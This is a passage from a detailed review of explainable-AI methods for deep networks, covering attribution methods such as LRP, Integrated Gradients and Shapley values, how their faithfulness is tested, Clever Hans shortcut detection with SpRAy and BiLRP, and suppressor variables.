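No method in the table gives Shapley values for a deep network. The results differ even for max(x₁, x₂) at (3, 1), where occlusion gives (2, 0), Integrated Gradients from zero gives (3, 0), and the Shapley values are (2.5, 0.5). LRP-α1β0 also gave (2.5, 0.5) in the previous section, but only for one way of building the network, whereas Shapley values depend only on the function.

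The match between Integrated Gradients and a Taylor expansion reveals a weakness of Integrated Gradients. The gradient of such a network is constant along a straight line from zero, so averaging it has no effect and the result is just gradient times input. Samek and colleagues therefore used a smoothed version in their experiments, with five steps from each of five random starting points near zero.

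### What makes an explanation good

When methods disagree, researchers have no correct explanation to compare them with, because an expert would already have to understand how the network decides in order to write one. Researchers could instead measure how much an explanation helps people with some task, but Samek and colleagues note that such studies are hard to set up. Both reviews therefore judge explanations by properties that a good explanation should have.

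*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* proposes two. Continuity means that nearly identical inputs should get nearly identical explanations. Its measure is the largest value, over all pairs of inputs, of

‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

where smaller is better. The authors slid a handwritten "2" across the input of a digit classifier and added up the relevance in each quarter of the image. The class score changed little. The scores from sensitivity analysis and gradient times input jumped about, and those from LRP with the deep Taylor rules moved fairly smoothly. But continuity is no more sufficient than conservation, since an even split of the score over all pixels satisfies both.

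Selectivity means that relevance should go to the features with the strongest effect on the score. Pixel-flipping measures it as follows:

1. Record the network's score.
2. Remove the feature with the highest relevance.
3. Repeat until no features are left, then plot the scores and compute the area under the curve.

A small area means the score fell quickly, so the heatmap found features that matter. In the 2018 demonstration, which blacked out patches of 4 × 4 pixels, deep Taylor LRP did better than the two gradient methods. Montavon, Samek and Müller warn that the result depends on the method of removing features, and that the altered images should stay as close as possible to real data.

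The 2021 review lists three criteria. The first is faithfulness, meaning whether the explanation represents how the model decides, and pixel-flipping is again the test. The second is human interpretability, meaning whether people can understand the explanation. The third is the practical matter of whether the method works on a given model and how fast it runs.

### The 2021 comparison

Samek and colleagues compared occlusion, Integrated Gradients and LRP on two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. VGG-16 is a plain stack of layers, while ResNet-50 is deeper and has skip connections, which carry activations past some layers. For pixel-flipping, Samek and colleagues filled in the removed pixels with a simple inpainting algorithm.

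All three methods beat a random ordering of the pixels by a wide margin. LRP did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, which Samek et al. (2021) attribute to VGG-16's standard pooling layers. With Integrated Gradients, the class score fell by far the fastest at first but then levelled off. On a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog, removing 10% of the pixels destroyed most of the class score, although the picture still looked almost intact.

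By the review's own rule, a faster drop means a more faithful explanation. Samek and colleagues conclude instead that Integrated Gradients had built an adversarial example by finding the pixels to which the network is most sensitive without finding the whole pattern it uses. That is a sensible reading of the picture, but the curve alone cannot show whether it is right or whether the network really does depend on those pixels, which would make the heatmap faithful to a fragile network.

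The other two criteria produced these figures:

| | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap file size, VGG-16 (bytes) | 698 | 5,795 | 1,828 |
| Heatmap file size, ResNet-50 (bytes) | 694 | 5,978 | 2,928 |
| Explanations per second, VGG-16 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 204.1 |
| Explanations per second, ResNet-50 | 4.0 | 8.7 | 188.7 |

LRP is much faster than occlusion because it takes only about three times as long as running the network once, while occlusion runs the network again for every patch. But LRP needs access to every layer and a suitable architecture. Integrated Gradients needs only gradients. Occlusion needs only outputs, so it also works on a model behind a web service.

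File size is a much weaker measure. The 2021 review treats a small JPEG file as a sign that people can read a heatmap easily, but JPEG files are small whenever a picture is smooth or blocky. The occlusion heatmaps were bound to be coarse because they came from patches of 32 × 32 pixels moved 16 pixels at a time, which gives 169 positions on an image of 224 × 224 pixels (without padding at the edges). A blank heatmap would have made an even smaller file. File size does detect clutter, which makes heatmaps hard to read, but it isn't based on tests with readers.

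If someone follows the 2018 review's advice and uses pixel-flipping to choose the LRP rules, a good pixel-flipping score is no longer independent evidence that the heatmap is faithful. Testing on new images would guard against rules that suit only a few images, but the rules could still suit only the pixel-flipping test. The 2021 comparison took its rules from an earlier overview of LRP by members of the group.

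### Randomizing the network

The 2021 comparison does not test whether a heatmap depends on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had proposed such a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and recomputed the heatmap after each step. If the heatmap hardly changes, it depends little on the learned weights. They also tried randomizing one layer at a time while the other layers kept their trained weights. In a separate test, they trained networks on shuffled labels and compared the heatmaps with those of normally trained networks.

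Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which works from the last convolutional layer, passed the test. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it passes gradients back through ReLU neurons, failed. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a neural network. For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the signs of the scores were considered. A bird was still visible in the heatmaps after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, but the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately.

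Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found evidence of a similar problem in LRP. They applied LRP with the α1β0 rule to three image networks. For each photograph, they explained the three most probable classes and a random mixture of ten others, and the resulting heatmaps were almost identical. They proposed contrastive LRP, which subtracts a heatmap for "everything except this class" from the heatmap for the class.

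Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, explained why this happens. Under α1β0, passing relevance down one layer means multiplying it by a matrix with no negative entries. Consider a toy network with two neurons in every layer, where each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other one. An explanation of class A starts as (1, 0) and an explanation of class B as (0, 1):

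| Layers passed | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After a few more layers, the classes were indistinguishable. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix. Such a matrix turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the later layers can change only the overall strength of the heatmap. Normalizing the heatmap removes this difference in strength.

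Negative entries can prevent the collapse. If each toy neuron passed 3 times its relevance straight down and −2 times its relevance to the other neuron, the relevance scores after two layers would be (13, −12) for one class and (−12, 13) for the other. The scores stay distinct but grow quickly in size, which is one way to see why gradient-like methods are noisy.

Sixt and colleagues' best-known example uses VGG-16 and a photograph of a cat and a dog. They computed one α1β0 heatmap for "Persian cat" and one for "King Charles spaniel", and scaled both from 0 to 1. The L1 norm of their difference was 0.000371. On 200 ImageNet images, the affected methods gave nearly the same heatmap for the true class as for a random one. The α2β1 rule converged too. LRP-0 did not, and neither did DeepLIFT, a related method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. *Investigating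 sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that heatmaps from DeepLIFT, and from methods that leave the gradient unmodified, change when the weights are randomized.

Mixing rules helped only partly. With LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutional ones, the VGG-16 heatmaps reacted to randomization, but the later layers could only make whole regions stronger or weaker, not pick out different details. On ResNet-50 the problem remained. These results are direct evidence against α1β0, the 2018 default for hidden layers, and less direct evidence against the 2021 advice to use the γ-rule in the lower convolutional layers, since that rule keeps some negative shares unless γ is very large.

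### The reply

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), including Samek, Montavon, Lapuschkin and Müller, answered for the Berlin group in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They began with a contradiction between tests. Guided Backpropagation and LRP do badly on tests that randomize the network, but they clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on tests that replace the highest-scoring patches of an image with blurred copies.

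Their first explanation is that noise scores well on the randomization test. SSIM, the usual measure of similarity between two heatmaps, is close to zero when they are unrelated. A method that produced random dots would therefore get an almost perfect score, and noisy gradients benefit in the same way.

The second explanation is that a partly randomized network keeps some of the original network's behavior. If the lower layers pass on no information about a patch of grass, no change to the upper layers can make the grass matter. Strong activations also tend to stay important. Binder and colleagues consider two groups of activations feeding into a neuron with random weights, where the activations in one group are at least K times as large as those in the other. For groups with the same number of activations and K = 10, their formula gives the smaller activations only about a 3% chance of contributing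 more. Skip connections preserve even more of the original behavior. When they randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated, and the LRP heatmap barely changed. Since the network had changed little, a faithful heatmap should have changed little too.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change, and Binder and colleagues claim little more than that. They accept that randomizing the weights should affect an explanation, and they would keep the test as a yes-or-no check. They also concede that occlusion tests make images less plausible and that the results depend on the kind of occlusion.

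But the reply does not resolve the problem in the cat-and-dog example. No part of the network was randomized there, yet α1β0 gave practically the same explanation for two different questions.

Montavon and Müller later worked on this problem with Maess and colleagues in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025). They cite earlier work on rank collapse and describe a trade-off between stability (freedom from noise) and sensitivity to the class. They put the explanations of all the classes for one image into a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. If the largest value is small, the explanation is stable. If all the other values are near zero, every class gets the same heatmap.

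For LRP, γ controls the trade-off. On VGG-16, γ = 0.005 gave noisy heatmaps that differed between classes, and γ = 0.3 gave clean heatmaps that differed much less. The combined measure of stability and sensitivity was best at γ = 0.04, but pixel-flipping was best at γ = 0.3. Someone who followed the 2018 advice and tuned this network's γ by pixel-flipping would have got heatmaps that distinguish poorly between classes. On a digit classifier, the two best values were closer, at 0.04 and 0.07.

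### Pixel-flipping since 2025

Researchers still use pixel-flipping and similar tests, such as deletion and insertion curves. An insertion curve starts from a degraded image and restores the most relevant pixels first. Much of the recent work is about how much the results depend on how the pixels are removed.

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, deleted, blurred or averaged randomly chosen pixels. The networks often changed their predictions even though most of the picture was still visible. In many of their comparisons, standard tests that alter pixels in these ways barely separated real heatmaps from random ones. By contrast, real heatmaps beat random ones by a wide margin in the 2021 comparison, which used inpainting. Cohen and colleagues instead had an image generator repaint the most relevant areas to look like the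 network's second choice of class, and checked whether the prediction switched to that class. On convolutional networks, SmoothGrad came first in the standard tests, while Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method, came first in the new one. The new ranking also agreed better with people's preferences, but people may prefer a heatmap because it looks right, even if it doesn't reflect what the network does.

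Grad-CAM did much worse in an industrial setting. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports deletion scores, where lower is better, on the inspection dataset WM-811K. Grad-CAM scored 0.486 on a ResNet, compared with 0.498 for removing pixels in random order, and 0.544 on a DenseNet, compared with 0.508 for random order. Attention rollout, a method for transformers, scored 0.221, compared with 0.480 for random order. So a method can pass the randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues and still do no better than chance at finding the pixels that matter, at least on this dataset and with this way of removing them.

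ROAR retrains the network after removing features, which avoids testing it on kinds of image it has never seen. However, its rankings are not stable. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), ROAR and most tests without retraining can rank the same method high when the most relevant features are removed first and low when the least relevant are removed first.

Some recent methods directly optimize the scores used to test them. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimizes the areas under the insertion and deletion curves, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a model to produce heatmaps that do well on them. The problem with tuning LRP by pixel-flipping therefore extends to these methods, because a good score shows mainly that the optimization worked. Both papers vary how they alter images, and *Learn to Rank* adds other measures. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which presents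 an attribution method for a newer kind of vision network, follows a more careful procedure. It fixed its settings first, tested on 1,000 held-out images with removed pixels set to the mean colour, and then repeated the test with blur.

"Faithfulness" also covers several measurements, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that they are not equivalent. One checks whether the relevance scores add up to the change in the output from a reference input. Any method that guarantees this sum passes that check automatically.

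## The advice to practitioners and how it holds up

Samek and colleagues also give six recommendations to people who want to use explanations in their own work. They draw these from three worked examples: a model that estimates age from faces, one that tells male from female voices, and one that predicts mortality. They use explanations to repair the model in the face example and to learn something from the model in the other two.

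### Guessing ages from faces

The Adience dataset contains 26,580 photographs of faces in eight age groups, from 0–2 to 60+. Samek and colleagues took a VGG-16 network trained to classify ImageNet photographs and trained it further on these faces. It picked the right age group 56.5% of the time, and the right group or a neighbouring one 90.0% of the time.

The first heatmaps were little help. Occlusion marked the background as evidence against the prediction, and the gradient and LRP-ε heatmaps switched between positive and negative too often to be readable. So the first recommendation is to "try different parameters of the explanation techniques". Using different LRP rules in different layers made the heatmaps clearer. In a photograph of a bald man, the baldness counted as evidence for the age groups 0–2 and 60+ and against 25–32.

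The researchers preferred the new settings because the heatmaps were easier to read, but being easier to read doesn't make a heatmap more faithful. Someone who follows this advice and keeps changing the settings until the picture makes sense may end up with the picture they expected.

The second recommendation is to "unmask 'Clever Hans' examples". Clever Hans was a horse whose trainer believed it could do arithmetic, but it was reacting to cues on the trainer's face. The age model used a similar shortcut, counting a broad smile as evidence against the 60+ group. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the training photographs, which cover the age groups very unevenly.

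The third recommendation is to "iteratively validate and improve the model". Samek and colleagues added a training stage on IMDB-WIKI, which has 523,051 photographs of celebrities, and kept about 260,000 of them to balance the ages. They assumed that older celebrities smile more in photographs than older people in Adience do. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.0%, or from 90.0% to 96.0% when counting predictions of a neighbouring age group as correct. In the new heatmaps, smiling no longer counted against 60+, but glasses had become a cue for older men.

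The rise in accuracy is weak evidence that removing the smile cue helped, since a quarter of a million extra faces would probably have improved the model anyway. The heatmaps that show the change come from four photographs, three of them of the same man. Comparing error rates for smiling and unsmiling people over 60, before and after the extra training, would have been a better test.

### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

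Looking through heatmaps by hand works for common cues but can easily miss rare ones. If a cue appears in a fifth of the images, ten random heatmaps will include at least one example 89% of the time. If it appears in one image in a thousand, a hundred random heatmaps will include no examples about 90% of the time.

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) is meant for this problem. It has three steps:

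1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Blur and standardize the heatmaps, so that small shifts and differences in strength don't matter.
3. Group similar heatmaps into clusters. Each cluster is a candidate for a separate strategy.

The clustering step starts from a matrix S of similarities between heatmaps. A common version computes the eigenvalues of L = I − D⁻¹S, where D is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of S. Suppose three heatmaps highlight a horse and two highlight a copyright tag, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between the groups. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, with one zero for each group. Real heatmaps never separate this neatly, so researchers look for a gap between small and large eigenvalues.

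Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied SpRAy to an older, shallower kind of image classifier trained on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. They found that the classifier used four strategies to recognize horses. One relied on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones, relied on a tag that appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

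A deep network trained on the same photographs did not rely on the tag, but SpRAy revealed a different flaw. The network recognized aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the pictures square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue sky. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. These cases are better established than the smile because the researchers altered the suspected cue and saw the prediction change.

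*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy to larger datasets. Samek and colleagues cite its example of an ImageNet network that recognized garbage trucks partly by a watermark in the bottom-left corner of the image. They write that such a cue artificially improves accuracy on the benchmark, but add in a footnote that this one made performance worse, because only the training images had the watermark. In medicine, *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) used SpRAy to study how classifiers exploit traces of the software that removes the skull from brain scans.

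The most demanding test of SpRAy so far gave poor results. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained networks on data with a known misleading cue and checked whether SpRAy could recover which images had it. In most of their nine dataset variants, the rarest kind of image made up only 1% of the 1,000 images. SpRAy did almost perfectly when the cue was the brightness of a plain background. It failed when the class was blond hair and the cue was the person's sex, and the heatmaps often grouped by background colour instead. SpRAy produced no usable set of labels for four of the nine variants. In one of the other five, only 6 of the 30 images it assigned to a rare group belonged there.

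Even the successes took a lot of human work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender tried many settings and then drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional maps of the heatmaps. They knew which cue they were looking for and doubt that someone without that knowledge could get the same results. They also found that ugly heatmaps sometimes clustered better than clear ones, which is another reason not to choose settings by how the heatmaps look.

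Their experiments still support the advice to look for Clever Hans strategies. One network scored 97.5% on validation images that shared the bias of its training data, but only 1.8% on the worst group in a balanced test. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender helped to invent, most often corrected the bias best, and it needs no labels from SpRAy. It alters an image until the prediction changes, and a teacher then checks whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. On the dataset with plain backgrounds, this raised average accuracy across the groups from 51.1% to 94.5%. The teacher in these experiments was a network trained on unbiased data, not a person.

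### Male and female voices

The voice example uses AudioMNIST, which contains 30,000 recordings of spoken digits by 60 people. To balance the sexes, Samek and colleagues used only 12 men and 12 women. A network identified the speaker's sex with 91.74% accuracy from the raw waveform, a list of 8,000 numbers. LRP showed that the network relied on the outer edge of the waveform, but people can't learn much from that.

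Their recommendation here is to "make your input features interpretable". They converted the recordings into spectrograms, pictures that show how strong each frequency is at each moment, and trained a new network on them. The heatmaps were now understandable and showed that the network relied on the lowest fundamental frequencies for male speakers and on the harmonics just above the fundamental for female speakers. This agrees with earlier research on voices and illustrates the fifth recommendation, to "gain insights by explaining predictions".

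Accuracy also rose, to 95.87%. The spectrograms may not have caused the increase, because the researchers also replaced the network with AlexNet, an image classifier. Each test set had only six speakers, and the waveform network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.60 percentage points across the test sets, about twice the improvement. The experiment does show that a more readable input doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

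Where retraining isn't possible, Samek and colleagues suggest translating the explanation instead, for example by calculating how much each frequency contributed to a decision the network made from a waveform.

### Features that work together

The mortality example comes from Lundberg and colleagues, who fitted a tree-based model to data on 14,407 people with 79 features each. As expected, Shapley values showed that higher age raised the predicted risk. But people of the same age got different scores for age, because its effect also depended on other features, including sex. At young ages the interaction made the risk slightly higher for women, around 60 it made the risk much higher for men, and at the highest ages the difference disappeared. The last of the six recommendations is therefore to "look at interactions to get deeper insights".

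For two features, the interaction is what the pair contributes beyond the sum of the separate contributions. The function max(x₁, x₂) at (3, 1) gives 3 with only the first feature present, 1 with only the second, and 3 with both. The interaction is 3 − 3 − 1 = −1, because the two features are partly redundant. SHAP interaction values divide it equally between the two off-diagonal cells of a table:

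| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | −0.5 |
| x₂ | −0.5 | 1 |

The rows add up to the ordinary Shapley values, 2.5 and 0.5, and the whole table adds up to 3. The redundancy is visible in the table but not in the ordinary values.

Seventy-nine features form 3,081 pairs, and Samek and colleagues warn that estimating interactions reliably takes more data than estimating single effects. Exact interaction values usually can't feasibly be computed for deep networks. Samek and colleagues also caution that interactions don't make a statistical model causal.

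BiLRP similarly scores pairs of image features to explain why a network represents two images as similar, where similarity is the dot product of their hidden representations, Σ_k φ_k(x) φ_k(x′). For each hidden neuron k, it runs LRP once on each image and multiplies the scores for each pair of features, one from each image. Suppose there is one hidden neuron, with a value of 4 for the first image and 2 for the second, and LRP divides these values between two features as (3, 1) and (2, 0). The similarity is 8, of which 6 comes from the first feature of each image and 2 from the second feature of image one paired with the first feature of image two. For two photographs of aeroplanes, BiLRP linked the front of one plane to the front of the other.

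### Clever Hans in models trained without labels

The worked examples all concern models trained on labelled data, but many current systems build on a foundation model trained on huge unlabelled collections. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, including Samek, Montavon and Müller, looked for false cues in models trained without labels. The journal version appeared as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

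The researchers built a COVID-19 classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a model of medical images. It reached 88.6% accuracy on chest X-rays from two sources. On the more varied source alone, accuracy was 75.2%, and the classifier wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the COVID-negative scans. BiLRP indicated that these errors arose because PubMedCLIP represented some COVID-19 scans as similar based on writing on the images. The general-purpose model CLIP likewise matched two pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. When the researchers put the logo on every truck picture, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. After they removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, accuracy on these pictures returned to 85.0%.

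Kauffmann and colleagues also studied a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which compares each picture with pictures of flawless products. They explained its decisions in terms of frequencies, as the 2021 review had suggested for sound, and found that it relied heavily on fine, high-frequency detail. Switching to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which removes such detail, raised the share of missed defects from 4% to 26%. Blurring the detector's input nearly eliminated this increase. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found Clever Hans strategies in every anomaly detector it examined and reduced them by combining several detectors.

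This is the best support for the cycle of finding a flaw, fixing it and checking again. The explanation pointed to a cue, the researchers intervened on it, and performance recovered under the conditions where it had dropped. The age example has no comparable test.

### A relevant feature can be unrelated to the target

The recommendation to gain insights from explanations is harder to defend. Suppose one microphone records a voice plus the hum of a machine, x₁ = s + d, and a second records only the hum, x₂ = d. If the voice and the hum are independent, the model f = x₁ − x₂ still recovers the voice perfectly. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses this example to introduce suppressor variables, features such as x₂ that have no statistical link to the target but still help a model predict it.

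At the input (3, 2) the output is 1. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients, LRP-0 and Shapley values with a zero baseline all give the attribution (3, −2), because they agree on any such linear model. A scientist who takes these scores as evidence about voices would wrongly conclude that the second microphone carries information about the voice.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, turn this into a general objection. They propose a requirement, the statistical association property, under which a method may mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. They list LIME, SHAP, LRP, Integrated Gradients and several others as methods that violate it. In one of their examples, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model uses age to correct for this,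 and an explanation that marks age as important could mislead a doctor into treating it as a risk factor. The same problem arises when an auditor finds that a hiring model uses an applicant's sex. The model may be using sex to discriminate, or to remove an irrelevant difference from another feature.

Faithfulness tests don't catch the mistake. Setting x₂ to zero changes the output from the correct 1 to 3, so a test that removes features confirms that x₂ matters. A simpler model doesn't help either, because the weights here, 1 and −1, are fully visible and are still easy to misread in the same way.

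The usual reply is that attributions describe the model, not the data. If the second microphone breaks and records 0, the output jumps to 3, and an engineer needs to know that. But if the machine gets louder, both recordings change and the output stays the same. The attribution (3, −2) correctly describes the effect of the broken microphone, but it is misleading about the effect of a louder machine. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to know which inputs a model uses. They object that people also expect to learn facts about the world from the scores.

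Samek and colleagues conceded in 2021 that it "remains unclear how to weigh the model and the data distribution" in an explanation. Shapley values depend heavily on this choice. One can compute them by setting absent features to zero, or by averaging the output given the features that are present. If s and d are normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, the second method gives an attribution of (1.25, −0.25) at (3, 2). The second microphone's score is closer to zero than under the first method, but it doesn't disappear.

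The Pattern method, which Haufe and colleagues favour, relates each feature separately to what the model predicts. It gives the second microphone zero because the hum is unrelated to the voice. But testing features one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination. Suppose the target is 1 when two coin tosses differ and 0 when they match. Neither toss alone helps predict the target, so neither could be called important under the statistical association property, although together they determine the target completely. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention diseases that depend on an interaction of several genes as something scientists hope to discover this way.

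The reply that attributions describe the model is good enough for finding faults in a model, but not for scientific discovery. The successes that Samek and colleagues report don't change this, because in most of them the explanation agreed with existing knowledge, as with the voices, the brain areas active in a task, or the features that doctors already use to choose a breast cancer therapy. Such agreement makes it unlikely that the highlighted features are suppressors. A new finding has no such support, so researchers would have to check it in the data or by experiment.

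### Explaining a model does not certify it

Samek and colleagues also warn against trusting a model because some of its explanations look sensible. Explanations can reveal faults on the inputs people have, but certifying a model would mean verifying its behaviour on every possible input, including kinds missing from the data. For example, if no test photograph of a car has a copyright tag, the heatmaps will not show that adding one makes the model classify the car as a horse.

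Explanations can also be manipulated. Samek and colleagues cite work in which an adversary altered a model so that its explanations changed drastically but its predictions stayed the same. In other work they cite, invisible changes to an input produced arbitrary explanations. A company that wants to hide a model's reliance on sex or race could show an auditor heatmaps that look harmless. For safety-critical uses, they suggest adding formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a model has a required property.
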